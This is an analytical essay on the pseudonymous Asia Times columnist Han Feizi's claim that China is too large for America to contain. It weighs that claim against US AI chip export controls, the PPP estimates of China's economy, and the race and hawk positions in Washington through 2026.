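# Han Feizi on the US-China AI race and the limits of American containment

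## Who Han Feizi is and which American policy the columns oppose

Han Feizi is the pen name of a columnist who writes for Asia Times, an English-language news site, about China's economy, technology and rivalry with the United States. The columnist argues that America is too weak relative to China to hold it back. Washington's main tool for holding back China in technology is export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. The United States first applied controls on advanced chips to a single Chinese company, Huawei, in 2019. It extended them to China as a whole in October 2022, mainly to slow the country's progress in artificial intelligence.

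### The columnist

Little about the writer is public. The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed the columnist for the podcast Manifold in *Letter from Beijing, with Han Feizi* (2024), and introduced a Beijing resident with an extensive background in finance and investment banking. The author line at Asia Times is shorter still: a "Beijing-based financial industry veteran". A few more details come from an early column, "From low trust to high in China", in which Han Feizi recalls living in Beijing more than twenty years ago, taking clients around the city for two decades, and deciding to leave Hong Kong after the protests of 2019. The manner is jokey and in the third person. At one point "Han Feizi" picks a needless quarrel with a taxi driver to find out whether Beijingers still shout back. (The driver nods politely.)

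The original Han Fei was a Chinese Legalist philosopher, executed on trumped-up charges in 233 BCE. Tradition credits him with *Han Feizi* ("Master Han Fei"), a book on rulership that invites comparison with Machiavelli's *The Prince*, as Zha notes in *China's Heart of Darkness*.

It is not known why a modern financier borrowed the name Han Feizi. When readers on Reddit argued that the columnist did not exist, Bradley K. Martin, an associate editor, replied in Asia Times. Martin had never spoken to the columnist and did not know the columnist's real name, but a couple of senior colleagues did, and they told Martin that the writer was ethnic Chinese. Martin wrote only that readers would have to wait for the columnist to explain the pseudonym.

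The columns are reliable evidence of what the columnist thinks, and they often lead to figures that anyone can check. They cannot serve as expert testimony, because outsiders cannot confirm the writer's career or find out what investments the writer holds. Even a confirmed career in finance would not make the writer an authority on chip factories.

In a column written after China's military parade of September 2025, Han Feizi puts China's economy at 2.5 times the size of America's at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in prices between countries. Readers can check much of the support for this figure, since Rafael Guthmann, an economist in Santiago, arrives at twice the American size using public World Bank price data. The columnist, who describes the sums as back-of-the-envelope, attributes the difference between the two estimates to a more generous allowance for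 the quality of Chinese goods, which readers have to take on trust.

The anecdotes about daily life are even weaker evidence, and the columnist concedes that Beijing may not represent the rest of China. Martin discloses that the outlet's largest shareholder is Chinese, but the outlet publishes more than one view. In January 2026 it ran *America's chip export controls are working*, by a writer who had warned before Donald Trump's return to office that cancelling the controls would sabotage American efforts to stand up to China.

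The columnist objects to the belief that an "American Goliath" could push around a "Chinese David" more than to any single regulation. The September 2025 column uses semiconductors as one of several examples. By the columnist's account, Washington cut off China's access to chip-design software and then backed down when China stopped exporting rare earths. How much that episode shows about the chip controls in general depends on what the controls are and how they work.

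### From one company to a whole country

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and smartphones, was the first large target. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, dates Huawei's loss of advanced components to that year.

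The listing left a gap because Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make them, and a sale from Taiwan to China was not an American export. So in 2020 the department extended its controls to chips made abroad in factories that used American machinery or design software, as almost every advanced factory did. Fortune (2020) reported that Samsung and SK hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, would stop supplying Huawei on 15 September, the day the new rule took effect. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the magazine that Huawei's supply had gone from "restricted" to "almost totally shut off".

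Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, found that the sanctions had exposed the two areas where China was weakest, factory equipment and design software, which showed Washington where to apply pressure. But Fuller also expected that as the sanctions widened, firms in China and elsewhere would become more willing to help Chinese efforts to get around them.

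In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from blacklisting individual companies to restricting chip sales to China as a whole. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, wrote that sellers needed a "hard-to-get license" to export advanced chips to China, and that the equipment used to make them was also restricted. The New York Times likened the package to a declaration of economic war, according to Foreign Affairs' *China Goes on Offensive* (2023).

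The United States went so far because of AI. Developers train AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised processors, and the processing power available to train and run models is called compute. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that it is a mistake to treat the controls as a policy about semiconductors. It estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 processors and that a single frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) could need millions by 2030. If that is right, a shortage of processors will limit how many frontier models a country can train. CSIS sees the controls as restricting China's supply of compute while American industrial policy and partnerships abroad expand the supply on the American side.

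### Chips, and the machines that make them

The October 2022 package contained two different kinds of control, and much confused argument about whether "the controls" work comes from running them together.

What counts for AI is total computing power, and in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a discussion published by a newsletter on Chinese technology, that total is the quality of the chips multiplied by their quantity. China can get chips from abroad or make them at home, so its total is roughly

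compute = (quality × number of foreign chips) + (quality × number of Chinese chips)

A control on chips affects the first bracket. The Commerce Department sets a performance threshold, and anyone selling a chip above it to a Chinese buyer must apply for a licence, which the department will probably refuse. Legal sales of the best processors then fall towards zero. The Chinese developer still has the processors it bought earlier, weaker foreign ones that stay under the threshold, whatever smugglers can supply, and time rented in data centres outside China. The effect comes quickly because AI companies want new processors every year. Washington can also reverse it easily by granting the licences.

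A developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them or training for longer. Suppose a training run needs 25,000 of the best processors, but the developer can buy only ones that are a third as fast. The run then takes three times as long, or it needs 75,000 processors and in practice somewhat more, because processors constantly exchange data and a bigger cluster loses more time to that. The developer also needs the electricity and buildings to run them. ChinaTalk's discussion accepts that many worse chips can add up to a great deal of computing power, but only "to a point".

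Controls on machines target the second bracket, the chips China makes for itself. Manufacturers grade their production by "process node", a figure in nanometres. The smaller the node, the more densely designers can pack circuits and the more powerful the chip. According to the journalist Alex W. Palmer, the main chip in a new smartphone has 10 to 20 billion transistors, each about the size of a virus. Only a few companies, mostly American, Dutch and Japanese, build equipment that can work at that size. The 2022 rules restricted equipment and materials for making chips below 16 nanometres, a level that Foreign Affairs notes was the cutting edge in 2014.

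A factory without the newest machines can still produce small circuits by passing each silicon wafer through older machines several times. Each pass takes time and adds defects, so the factory turns out fewer working chips at a higher cost. The control therefore lowers both terms in the second bracket, but slowly. Machines already in the factory keep running for years if someone can service them and supply parts. The damage grows as the rest of the industry moves to equipment China cannot buy.

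Each control would be weak without the other. By itself, a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers a captive home market and a strong reason to improve, so the United States also restricts the machines they would need to supply that market. Denying China the machines would achieve little while Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors, could ship its best products to Chinese customers. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* also describes major collateral damage to the American firms that make chip equipment, one of the few areas in which the country still does advanced manufacturing itself.

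If both controls hold, Chinese developers train smaller models or train them later, and they run fewer experiments. They can also serve fewer users, because a model needs compute each time it answers a question. A shortage of compute could therefore slow both frontier development and diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. The controls do not limit access to ideas, since Chinese engineers can read published research as easily as anyone else and can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt.

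### Closing the gaps, 2023 to January 2025

The first threshold for chips was easy to get under. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its leading processors and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of them, according to *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and continued to import billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment. SemiAnalysis blamed the Commerce Department's standards.

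On 29 August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with an advanced processor made in China by the chipmaker SMIC. People in national security normally ignore phone launches, as CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* remarks, but this one marked Huawei's return to 5G phones after the controls had shut it out of the technology. In October the administration tightened the rules by dropping the test of connection speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. The Republican congressmen Mike McCaul and Mike Gallagher still attacked the administration for botching enforcement, Taipei Times (2023) reported.

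Another round of export controls followed in December 2024, covering more types of equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* supported the aim but disliked the method. It argued that the administration was cutting off technologies one at a time, which gave China the chance to replace each before losing the next. This objection is serious even on the policy's own terms, because a ban imposed in stages warns buyers of later restrictions and lets them stockpile.

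The last measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, set licensing conditions for the sale of AI chips to most of the world, partly to stop processors reaching China through third countries. It also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models for the first time, but did not cover open-weight models. China's Commerce Ministry objected, in remarks carried by the state-run Global Times, that the rule stretched American jurisdiction abroad and obstructed other countries' normal trade with China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, and by April 2026 Congress was working on its own controls, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes.

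### "Small yard, high fence" or containment

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the approach a high fence around a small yard. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains that the idea was to cut off only advanced technology with military relevance. It compares the approach to CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which the United States and its partners denied cutting-edge military technology to the Soviet bloc.

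Critics call the policy containment, which means holding back a rival's power, in this case by denying China advanced technology. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in May 2025 that the United States "continues to suppress and contain" China's right to development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*. In *America Can't Stop China's Rise*, Chan, Harburg and Mahbubani (2023) quote the official rationale about military, intelligence and surveillance uses but conclude that Washington is really trying to stop China's growth. Americans use the word too. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Taking on the World's Factory* has "a path to contain China" in its subtitle. It covers legacy chips, the older kind found in cars and appliances, which would not belong in a small yard of military technology. But the memo is a proposal from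 outside government, so it is weak evidence of official intentions.

Sullivan's speech of September 2022 is better evidence. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* quotes him giving up the practice of staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said. The yard may contain few products, but the lead Washington wants in them has no upper limit. AI processors also have general uses. The chip that helps design a missile can read hospital scans, so Chinese hospitals lose access to it along with the army.

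So the security rationale may be sincere and the effects may still reach far into civilian life. "Containment" seems a fair description of the AI policy up to January 2025, but it overstates the policy toward the Chinese economy as a whole, since most trade between the two countries continued. The distinction matters here because the columnist argues mainly about the whole economy. China could be far too large for America to coerce in a trade dispute and still be short of the machines it needs to make the best chips.

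## The argument that China cannot be contained

Most of the argument against containment appears in three of the columns, from about June 2024, April 2025 and about September 2025. None of them is about chips or AI, and none sets out the argument in order, so a reader has to piece it together.

The 2024 column disputes the World Bank's estimate of the size of China's economy. Asia Times ran it soon after the Bank published new price comparisons in May. The subject came up again in the Manifold interview, released on 7 November 2024. One of Hsu's chapter headings describes the Chinese economy as "significantly larger" than the American one, and another mentions "the myth of American exceptionalism".

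The April 2025 column appeared during the tariff fight. *Michael Pettis' Misleading American Narrative on China* (2025), a blog post that condenses the column, dates it to 14 April and gives its title as "Michael Pettis misleading the American zeitgeist on China". Pettis is a former bond trader who teaches at Peking University, and Han Feizi thinks his ideas misled the people around Donald Trump. By September 2025 Han Feizi was describing an America already in retreat in both trade and defence. The columnist is American and writes as someone warning fellow Americans.

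Put together, the argument runs:

1. China trains many more engineers and able mathematicians than the United States does.
2. China's economy is two to three times the size of America's at PPP, and it can manage without American shoppers.
3. Chinese factories make so much of what America needs that Washington cannot squeeze China for long without causing shortages at home.
4. Washington believes China to be smaller, weaker and more dependent than it is, and so keeps picking fights that it then has to abandon.

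Conclusion: America cannot push China around, and should put its effort into its own schools and cities.

The conclusion loosely covers export controls, since denying China technology is one way of pushing it around. But for each premise to show that denial must fail, the three columns would also need to explain how China would get the particular technology it can no longer buy, and they mostly don't.

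### Engineers

Chinese universities graduate 6.7 times as many engineers each year as American universities, according to the September 2025 column, which gives no source. Han Feizi uses the figure to explain how China's arms makers can bring out new missiles, drones, fighter planes and submarines so quickly, much as its car makers flood the world with new models. China has about four times America's population, so the ratio per head is about 1.6.

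In the April column, Han Feizi goes further, claiming, again without a source, that China has 45 times as many students as America who would rank in the top few percent of Americans at mathematics. The columnist also guesses that 20-30% of Chinese high-school students would reach the 99th percentile on the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The column does cite the Nature Index, in which nine of the top ten research universities are Chinese, up from none 25 years ago. It also cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which finds that China leads in 57 of the 64 technologies it tracks, whereas America led in 60 of them two decades ago. Han Feizi expects these trends to continue for about another 25 years.

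The argument is that a large supply of engineers would defeat export controls. A control forces a country to reinvent something it used to buy, and how long that takes depends partly on how many capable people work on it. A country with engineers to spare can set several teams on one problem and let most of them fail. The argument seems right for cars and drones, where Chinese firms can buy or build nearly every tool they need.

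Chipmaking machines are a harder case because building one takes years of trial runs and suppliers with unwritten know-how, so doubling the number of engineers will not halve the time. The university and technology rankings do not settle the matter either, since both count published research, and a country can lead the world in papers about a technology it cannot yet manufacture. The premise gives good reason to think that China will eventually make much of what America withholds, but not to predict when. Washington wants to keep a lead over China, and even a delay of several years would help.

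### The size of the economy

The World Bank's 2024 figures put China's economy in 2022 at 125% of America's at purchasing power parity, up from an earlier estimate of 119%. In a 2024 Asia Times column, Han Feizi argues that this is absurdly low. According to the column, China in 2023 generated twice as much electricity as the United States, produced 12.6 times as much steel and 22 times as much cement, and made 30.2 million vehicles to America's 10.6 million. Chinese consumers bought 434 million smartphones to Americans' 144 million and spent twice as much on luxury goods, though Americans took more flights. Han accepts that nearly all of these figures count units and need adjusting for quality, but doubts that any reasonable adjustment could reduce such multiples to 125%.

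The column also has an explanation for how the Bank could go wrong. To compare economies at PPP, statisticians take what a country spends on something and divide by the local price level:

volume = spending ÷ price

The Bank's researchers visited 16,000 shops in China to collect prices, which the columnist accepts. The columnist disputes the spending figures, which the Bank takes from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The bureau inherited a communist system of accounts that treated services as a cost of producing goods and left them out of the total. When it first converted its figures to the United Nations system in 1985, it added only 13% for services, and by the columnist's account it has been slow to correct the shortfall since. If spending on services is still missing, the Bank's estimate of volume will be too low even if its prices are accurate. The columnist also suggests that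 China has a motive to report a modest GDP, because it helped the country win trade concessions decades ago and now helps it keep its status as a developing country.

The weak part of the argument is the size of the correction. About six months before the 2024 column, the columnist thought that China's GDP needed raising by 25-40%. The column increases the correction to "a multiple of two", based largely on shopping in the intervening months. The evidence includes a $2,600 carbon-fibre bicycle that the columnist rates as equal to a $15,000 Trek, earphones for $7.65, and a sturdy umbrella for $2.20. Doubling the Bank's figure of 125% of American GDP gives 2.5 times the American economy, the same figure the columnist used in September 2025.

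By then the claim had better support from Rafael Guthmann's work on World Bank data, which Han Feizi takes up. Guthmann compares China with Mexico, which the Bank rates as about equally rich per person in 2023, at $22,687 for China and $21,905 for Mexico. He divides the PPP value that the Bank assigns to each kind of good by the physical quantity that people consumed. PPP values use common prices, so a unit of electricity should count for about the same in both countries. Instead, the Chinese goods come out at less than half the value per unit of the same goods in Mexico. Better quality might explain a gap in cars or housing, but not in electricity, because a kilowatt-hour is the same in both countries.

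The comparison with Mexico alone does not show whether China's figures are too low or Mexico's too high. The column's check on cars avoids this problem. The Bank's data imply that the average car sold in China in 2023 cost $12,131, less than half the price reported by the Chinese car site Autohome and less than half the price implied by the statistics bureau's own retail figures. This is decent evidence of an undercount in one product. It also changes the columnist's explanation, which in 2024 placed the missing output in services and now includes cars, housing and electricity as well.

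If the 2.5 figure is right, the average Chinese person would still produce only about 60% as much as the average American, but the state and large companies would draw on a much bigger total. A large economy can pay for substitutes when a rival cuts off supplies, and its home market can keep the makers of those substitutes in business while their products are still poor. China buys 434 million smartphones a year, so a struggling chip designer there has plenty of potential customers. The columnist never applies this reasoning to chips, though it is probably the best way to argue that China's size would make denial fail.

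Han Feizi uses Russia as an example. American presidents dismissed its economy as smaller than Italy's and assumed that sanctions would break it. Han Feizi points out that at PPP it was twice the size of Italy's and bigger than Germany's or Japan's, and that it proved flexible enough to sustain the war. This is a fair warning about judging an opponent by nominal GDP, but it is less useful as a guide to chip controls. Russia held out by producing arms, oil and gas, which it already knew how to do, and did not have to catch up at the frontier of a technology that it had always imported.

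### Factories and rare earths

The columnist's figures are most reliable for industry. China's industrial value added at PPP is about $12 trillion, against America's $4 trillion, and these totals, unlike those for consumption, agree closely with the physical quantities. Guthmann puts China's manufacturing output, a part of industry, at more than four times America's.

Han Feizi argues that China cannot be contained because a country that makes so much of what its rival uses can retaliate. In the September 2025 column, the columnist counts three times that year when Trump "folded".

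- In Geneva, he agreed to a 90-day truce after rising tariffs threatened to empty American shops and leave factories without parts.
- When China cut off rare earths, Washington relaxed its measures against Chinese students and its curbs on jet engines, as well as those on chip-design software.
- When the truce ran out, he extended it for another 90 days.

China restored only part of its rare-earth exports and withheld the rest as leverage in the negotiations. Han Feizi's April column also argues that America could not simply make the missing goods itself, because its workforce is organised around selling assets such as shares, bonds and property, and lacks manufacturing skills.

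The rare-earth episode is the only case in the three columns in which Washington lifts a technology control, so the argument relies heavily on it. The episode shows that China could pressure Washington into lifting a control, but not that the control was ineffective while in force. China presumably used some of its strongest leverage to regain access to the design software because its engineers wanted it. Washington's concessions also did not include the most advanced AI processors or the machines that make them. Whether China could obtain those in the same way depends on how long it dominates the supply of rare earths, which the columnist does not discuss.

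### What Washington gets wrong

Han Feizi blames American overconfidence on a series of flattering ideas. In the April column, Han Feizi argues Francis Fukuyama's claim that history had ended with the victory of liberal democracy sent the country into "exceptionalist bliss" after the Soviet collapse. Pettis then reassured an anxious America, Han Feizi complains, by forecasting for two decades that China's growth would fall to 2-4%, while the economy actually grew two to three times as fast. People who believed Pettis, or who looked only at nominal GDP, thought they were starting a trade war with an economy 36% smaller than their own.

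The mistake that annoys Han Feizi most is the belief that China needs American consumers. Pettis holds that Asian countries favour production over consumption and leave America to buy the surplus. Han Feizi replies that demand has no value by itself. The Vietnamese sell trainers to Americans to earn dollars, which they can turn into Treasury bonds, Apple shares or a house in Malibu. A country that loses its American customers therefore loses a way of acquiring American assets, but it can still sell its goods to someone else or use them at home.

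This argument is partly right in the long run, but the columnist overstates it. The same column grants that China used the open American market "for growth and employment", which seems to mean that China benefited from American demand. A factory that loses its largest customer lays off workers right away, regardless of what the dollars from those sales would eventually have bought.

A bigger difficulty is that the point concerns tariffs, which make it harder for China to sell to America. Export controls stop America from selling to China. China could do without American shoppers and still need American chips or Dutch machines. The columnist's best-developed criticism of Washington's assumptions therefore does not address the assumption behind the chip controls, that China cannot soon replace certain foreign products.

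The controls also do not depend on believing that China is small or stagnant. An official who accepted every figure in the three columns might conclude, as the columnist does, that America must give up, but might equally decide that America especially should not sell the best processors to a rival with 2.5 times the economy and 6.7 times the engineering graduates. Overconfidence may explain why Washington started the tariff war, but it does not explain the controls well, because they began from fear of China's progress.

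### What the columns say about AI

The 2024 column contains very little about AI. It notes that Chinese technology companies had cut the price of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) "to basically free", as one more example of the price wars that official statistics miss, along with hot towels in restaurants and free bottled water at the hairdresser. This has some bearing on the spread of AI, since cheaper models spread faster, but the columnist does not pursue the point.

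In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and many people took this as proof that the chip controls had failed. Han Feizi does not mention it in the April and September columns. The emphasis of the columns shifts from correcting statistics in 2024 to announcing an American climb-down in 2025, but for this Han Feizi cites tariffs, rare earths, a military parade and a new Pentagon strategy. The chapter headings of the November 2024 interview do not mention AI either.

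A later Manifold episode does cover AI in China and semiconductors. Hsu recorded it at Tsinghua University in Beijing with three Americans who study or work there, and he notes in *Letter from Beijing 2* that Han Feizi was "also in the room". The opinions in the episode are the guests', not Han Feizi's.

None of the three columns discusses AI risk or superintelligence. They treat technology as something that gradually makes a country richer or better armed, as ships and cars do. On that view, if China is two years behind in AI, it loses about two years of benefits. An American who expects the leader in AI to gain a decisive advantage would not accept this, and the columns contain no reply to that objection.

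The premises could still be applied to AI. Able mathematicians can become AI researchers, and a country that generates twice as much electricity can power more data centres, although the columnist cites electricity only as a measure of size. But the premises don't explain how China would get good processors in large numbers. The September column uses the trading of "Mag 7 shares" as an example of what economies do when they are badly suited to war. The Magnificent Seven are the largest American technology companies, including Nvidia. The column is joking about the stock market, but it overlooks the part of the American economy that matters most for AI.

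### Stopping China, speeding it up and being overtaken

People who call the controls futile may mean that the controls fail to stop China, that they speed up its self-reliance, or that China will overtake America anyway. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

Han Feizi is most definite about China overtaking America. The columnist writes that China "is NOT the world's second-largest economy", meaning that it has already overtaken America in total output, and makes much the same claim about research in the April column. The claim about output follows directly if the PPP figures hold up, but it does not extend to AI while China is short of compute. Han Feizi also implies that America has a way to recover, writing in the April column that tariffs and subsidies will achieve nothing unless Americans fix their education system.

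The columnist makes only a general claim that controls fail to stop China. The claim is about America's power to coerce, and the design software is the one example from technology. The premises support the claim for any product where China can retaliate hard enough or has time to develop a substitute. Extending it to the best chips over the next few years would require evidence about how fast Chinese chipmakers are improving.

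Critics of the controls often claim that they speed up China's self-reliance, but this claim appears in none of the three columns. The argument for it would be that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive home market. The columnist's premises cover the engineers and customers this would require, but not the effect of the controls. They may even weaken the claim, since if China is rising because of its schools, factories and size, it would have learned to make advanced chips anyway, and the controls did little to speed that up.

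## How Washington's race and hawk positions answer the argument

Two positions dominate the debate in Washington about AI and China. The race position is that the United States should build and spread the strongest AI before China does. The hawk position adds that the United States should deny China the means to build advanced AI. Many politicians hold both, and the difference becomes obvious only when someone asks whether Nvidia should sell its chips to Chinese customers.

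Both camps agree with Han Feizi that the two countries are in a contest. The columnist thinks America entered it after badly misjudging its own strength. The race camp thinks America leads in the technology that matters most and can stay ahead by moving fast, while hawks worry that it will lose that lead by selling to China.

### Spreading American AI, perhaps even to China

The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. It reasoned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The administration therefore wanted to build data centres faster and help American companies export complete systems, from chips to models, to friendly countries. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls, so even the main statement of the race position includes part of the hawk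 position.

Some people in the race camp would extend the exports to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) puts Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on this side. Huang and other technology figures argue that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. A Chinese developer who builds everything around Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch, and Washington could use that dependence later. The argument could be right even though Nvidia would profit from the policy.

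Huang's camp agrees with Han Feizi that China can replace what America withholds, but they disagree about who depends on whom. Han Feizi thinks American factories and shops already need China more than China needs America. Huang's camp hopes to reverse that dependence for at least one product.

But China has to want the chips. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that after Washington allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor, Beijing made its companies get approval before buying any. Citing remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Graylin adds that Nvidia had not yet sold any. Beijing is evidently aware of the risk of dependence, since it restricts its own companies' purchases.

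Selling hardware to third countries has a different drawback. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a platform to spread. The race camp could therefore lose much of the market for models even if it wins the market for hardware.

### Why hawks concentrate on hardware

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, set out the hawks' reasoning in four steps in Welch and Schneider (2024), *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*:

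1. The United States is in strategic competition with China.
2. Semiconductors and AI will shape the 21st century.
3. AI needs data, algorithms and hardware, and hardware is where liberal democracies have the best chance of a lasting advantage.
4. Only "aggressive government intervention" can maintain that advantage.

Han Feizi would accept that the countries are competing. But the columnist measures national power mostly by output, engineers and weapons, and hawks think AI could outweigh them. CSIS describes a view among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty".

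The hawks' case is strongest on hardware, because advanced chips are physical goods that a government can stop at the border. Hardware controls don't stop algorithms from spreading, and China has plenty of data. The many engineers and mathematicians the columnist cites are most useful for algorithms, where hawks don't expect a lasting American advantage.

Hawks want the government involved because companies will sell whatever the rules allow. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Schneider that after the October 2022 controls, China's share of purchases from the major makers of chip equipment rose from around 30% to the high 40s. Greg Allen of CSIS argued in the same discussion that Washington needs other governments to join in, or their companies will fill the gap. Schneider disagreed, arguing that almost all advanced equipment contains American technology, so Washington could instead threaten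 foreign sellers with enormous fines.

Schneider calls writing effective controls "relatively straightforward", which seems too optimistic. The discussion took place in December 2024, before China cut off rare earths and Washington gave ground on chip-design software. Han Feizi's argument is most useful here, because a control that works technically can still fail if the government enforcing it has to trade it away.

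The two sides also have different goals. The columnist asks whether America can push China around. In Asia Times, a defender of the controls wrote that they are "not killing China's chip industry" but are slowing it down. CSIS argues that the aim is to raise the cost of competing, not to achieve a perfect embargo. CSIS accepts that China can probably assemble 100,000 processors for one training run, as the largest American projects did, but expects improvised supplies to fall short once a frontier model needs millions.

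So one excellent Chinese model would not refute the hawks, although it would refute a politician who had promised to stop China. But hawks need to say how much delay they expect, since otherwise they can call almost any outcome a success.

### When a lead of months could matter

Delay becomes far more valuable if AI can speed up AI research. In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, a laboratory uses its models to help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Laboratories already use AI to write code and improve how their chips run. Rhodium Group judges that models cannot yet build their successors without people, but may be getting close.

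Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both work at the same pace. The American laboratory's models then double its pace of research. In the six months before the Chinese laboratory reaches that point, the American one does work that would previously have taken a year. The Chinese laboratory is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in completed research has doubled. If each new generation of models speeds up the work again, the gap in ability keeps growing.

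Compute could also widen the calendar gap. AI systems that do research need processors, both to run and to carry out their experiments, so a country with fewer processors would get a smaller speed-up. This is why hawks see the next few years as a limited window to use the American advantage in compute.

A lead in ability is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the follower cannot undo in time, such as disabling the follower's AI projects. The follower might also catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods, or the speed-up from self-improvement might fade as experiments and chip supplies become the bottleneck. Huang's camp expects self-improvement to be an ordinary step in AI development, and Han Feizi would presumably agree.

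Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a further reason for strict controls. As Rhodium Group describes it, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, America can safely slow down only if China does too. A hawk may therefore want America to build advanced AI more slowly, which the race camp would strongly oppose. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so, like Nvidia, it has a commercial interest in how strict the controls are.

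Rhodium Group estimated how the choice of policy would affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute. In its transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal under which Chinese firms rent American compute through the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington restricts remote access, curbs smuggling and takes back the H200 licences. The ratios for 2030 are:

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
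|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If China's chip production grows at the same speed whatever Washington does, strict controls always help America. But Huang's camp thinks strict controls would make production grow fast. If so, Washington would be choosing between a deal with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and both lead to a ratio of 5 to 1.

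It is hard to know how strong that link is. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a Chinese "whole-of-nation effort" in response to the controls, which supports Huang's camp. Yet Beijing also limits purchases of chips that America is willing to sell, so it seems determined to become self-reliant with or without the controls. Han Feizi's premises suggest the same, which oddly supports the hawks.

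Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. A hawk who expects AI to transform research within a year or two will care much more about 2027 than 2030.

### American policy since January 2025

Trump dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, then moved much closer to Huang's position that December by allowing Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026), the government negotiated a 25% share of the revenue.

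The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips, but now reviews applications case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number that American customers receive. Sellers must also show that the exports won't take factory capacity from American orders. Pensalwar writes that regulators then approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba and Tencent.

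Allowing the sales looks like the retreat Han Feizi would predict, but the columnist's explanation may not apply. Washington could have allowed them because it feared Chinese retaliation, wanted to keep China dependent, or wanted the money. Only the first reason would support the claim that China is too strong to coerce.

Congress meanwhile moved towards the hawks. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license the rental of controlled chips as well as their export. Its sponsor, the Republican Michael Lawler, told Congress that cloud computing gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Chatham House explains that another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their AI chips stay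 in authorised places.

In November the administration tightened the rules itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule uses the term "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The bureau justifies the rule by citing weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

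Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading processor of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

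The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Pensalwar also objects that it covers the supply of hardware but not its rental. The House bill would close that gap.

The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also face the threat of import restrictions. Much of containment works by putting pressure on third countries. Han Feizi's comparison of American and Chinese strength is of little use in judging whether Washington can coerce Malaysia.

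The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. That is evidence against the view that Washington always backs down. But the administration's aims remained mixed. In its press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

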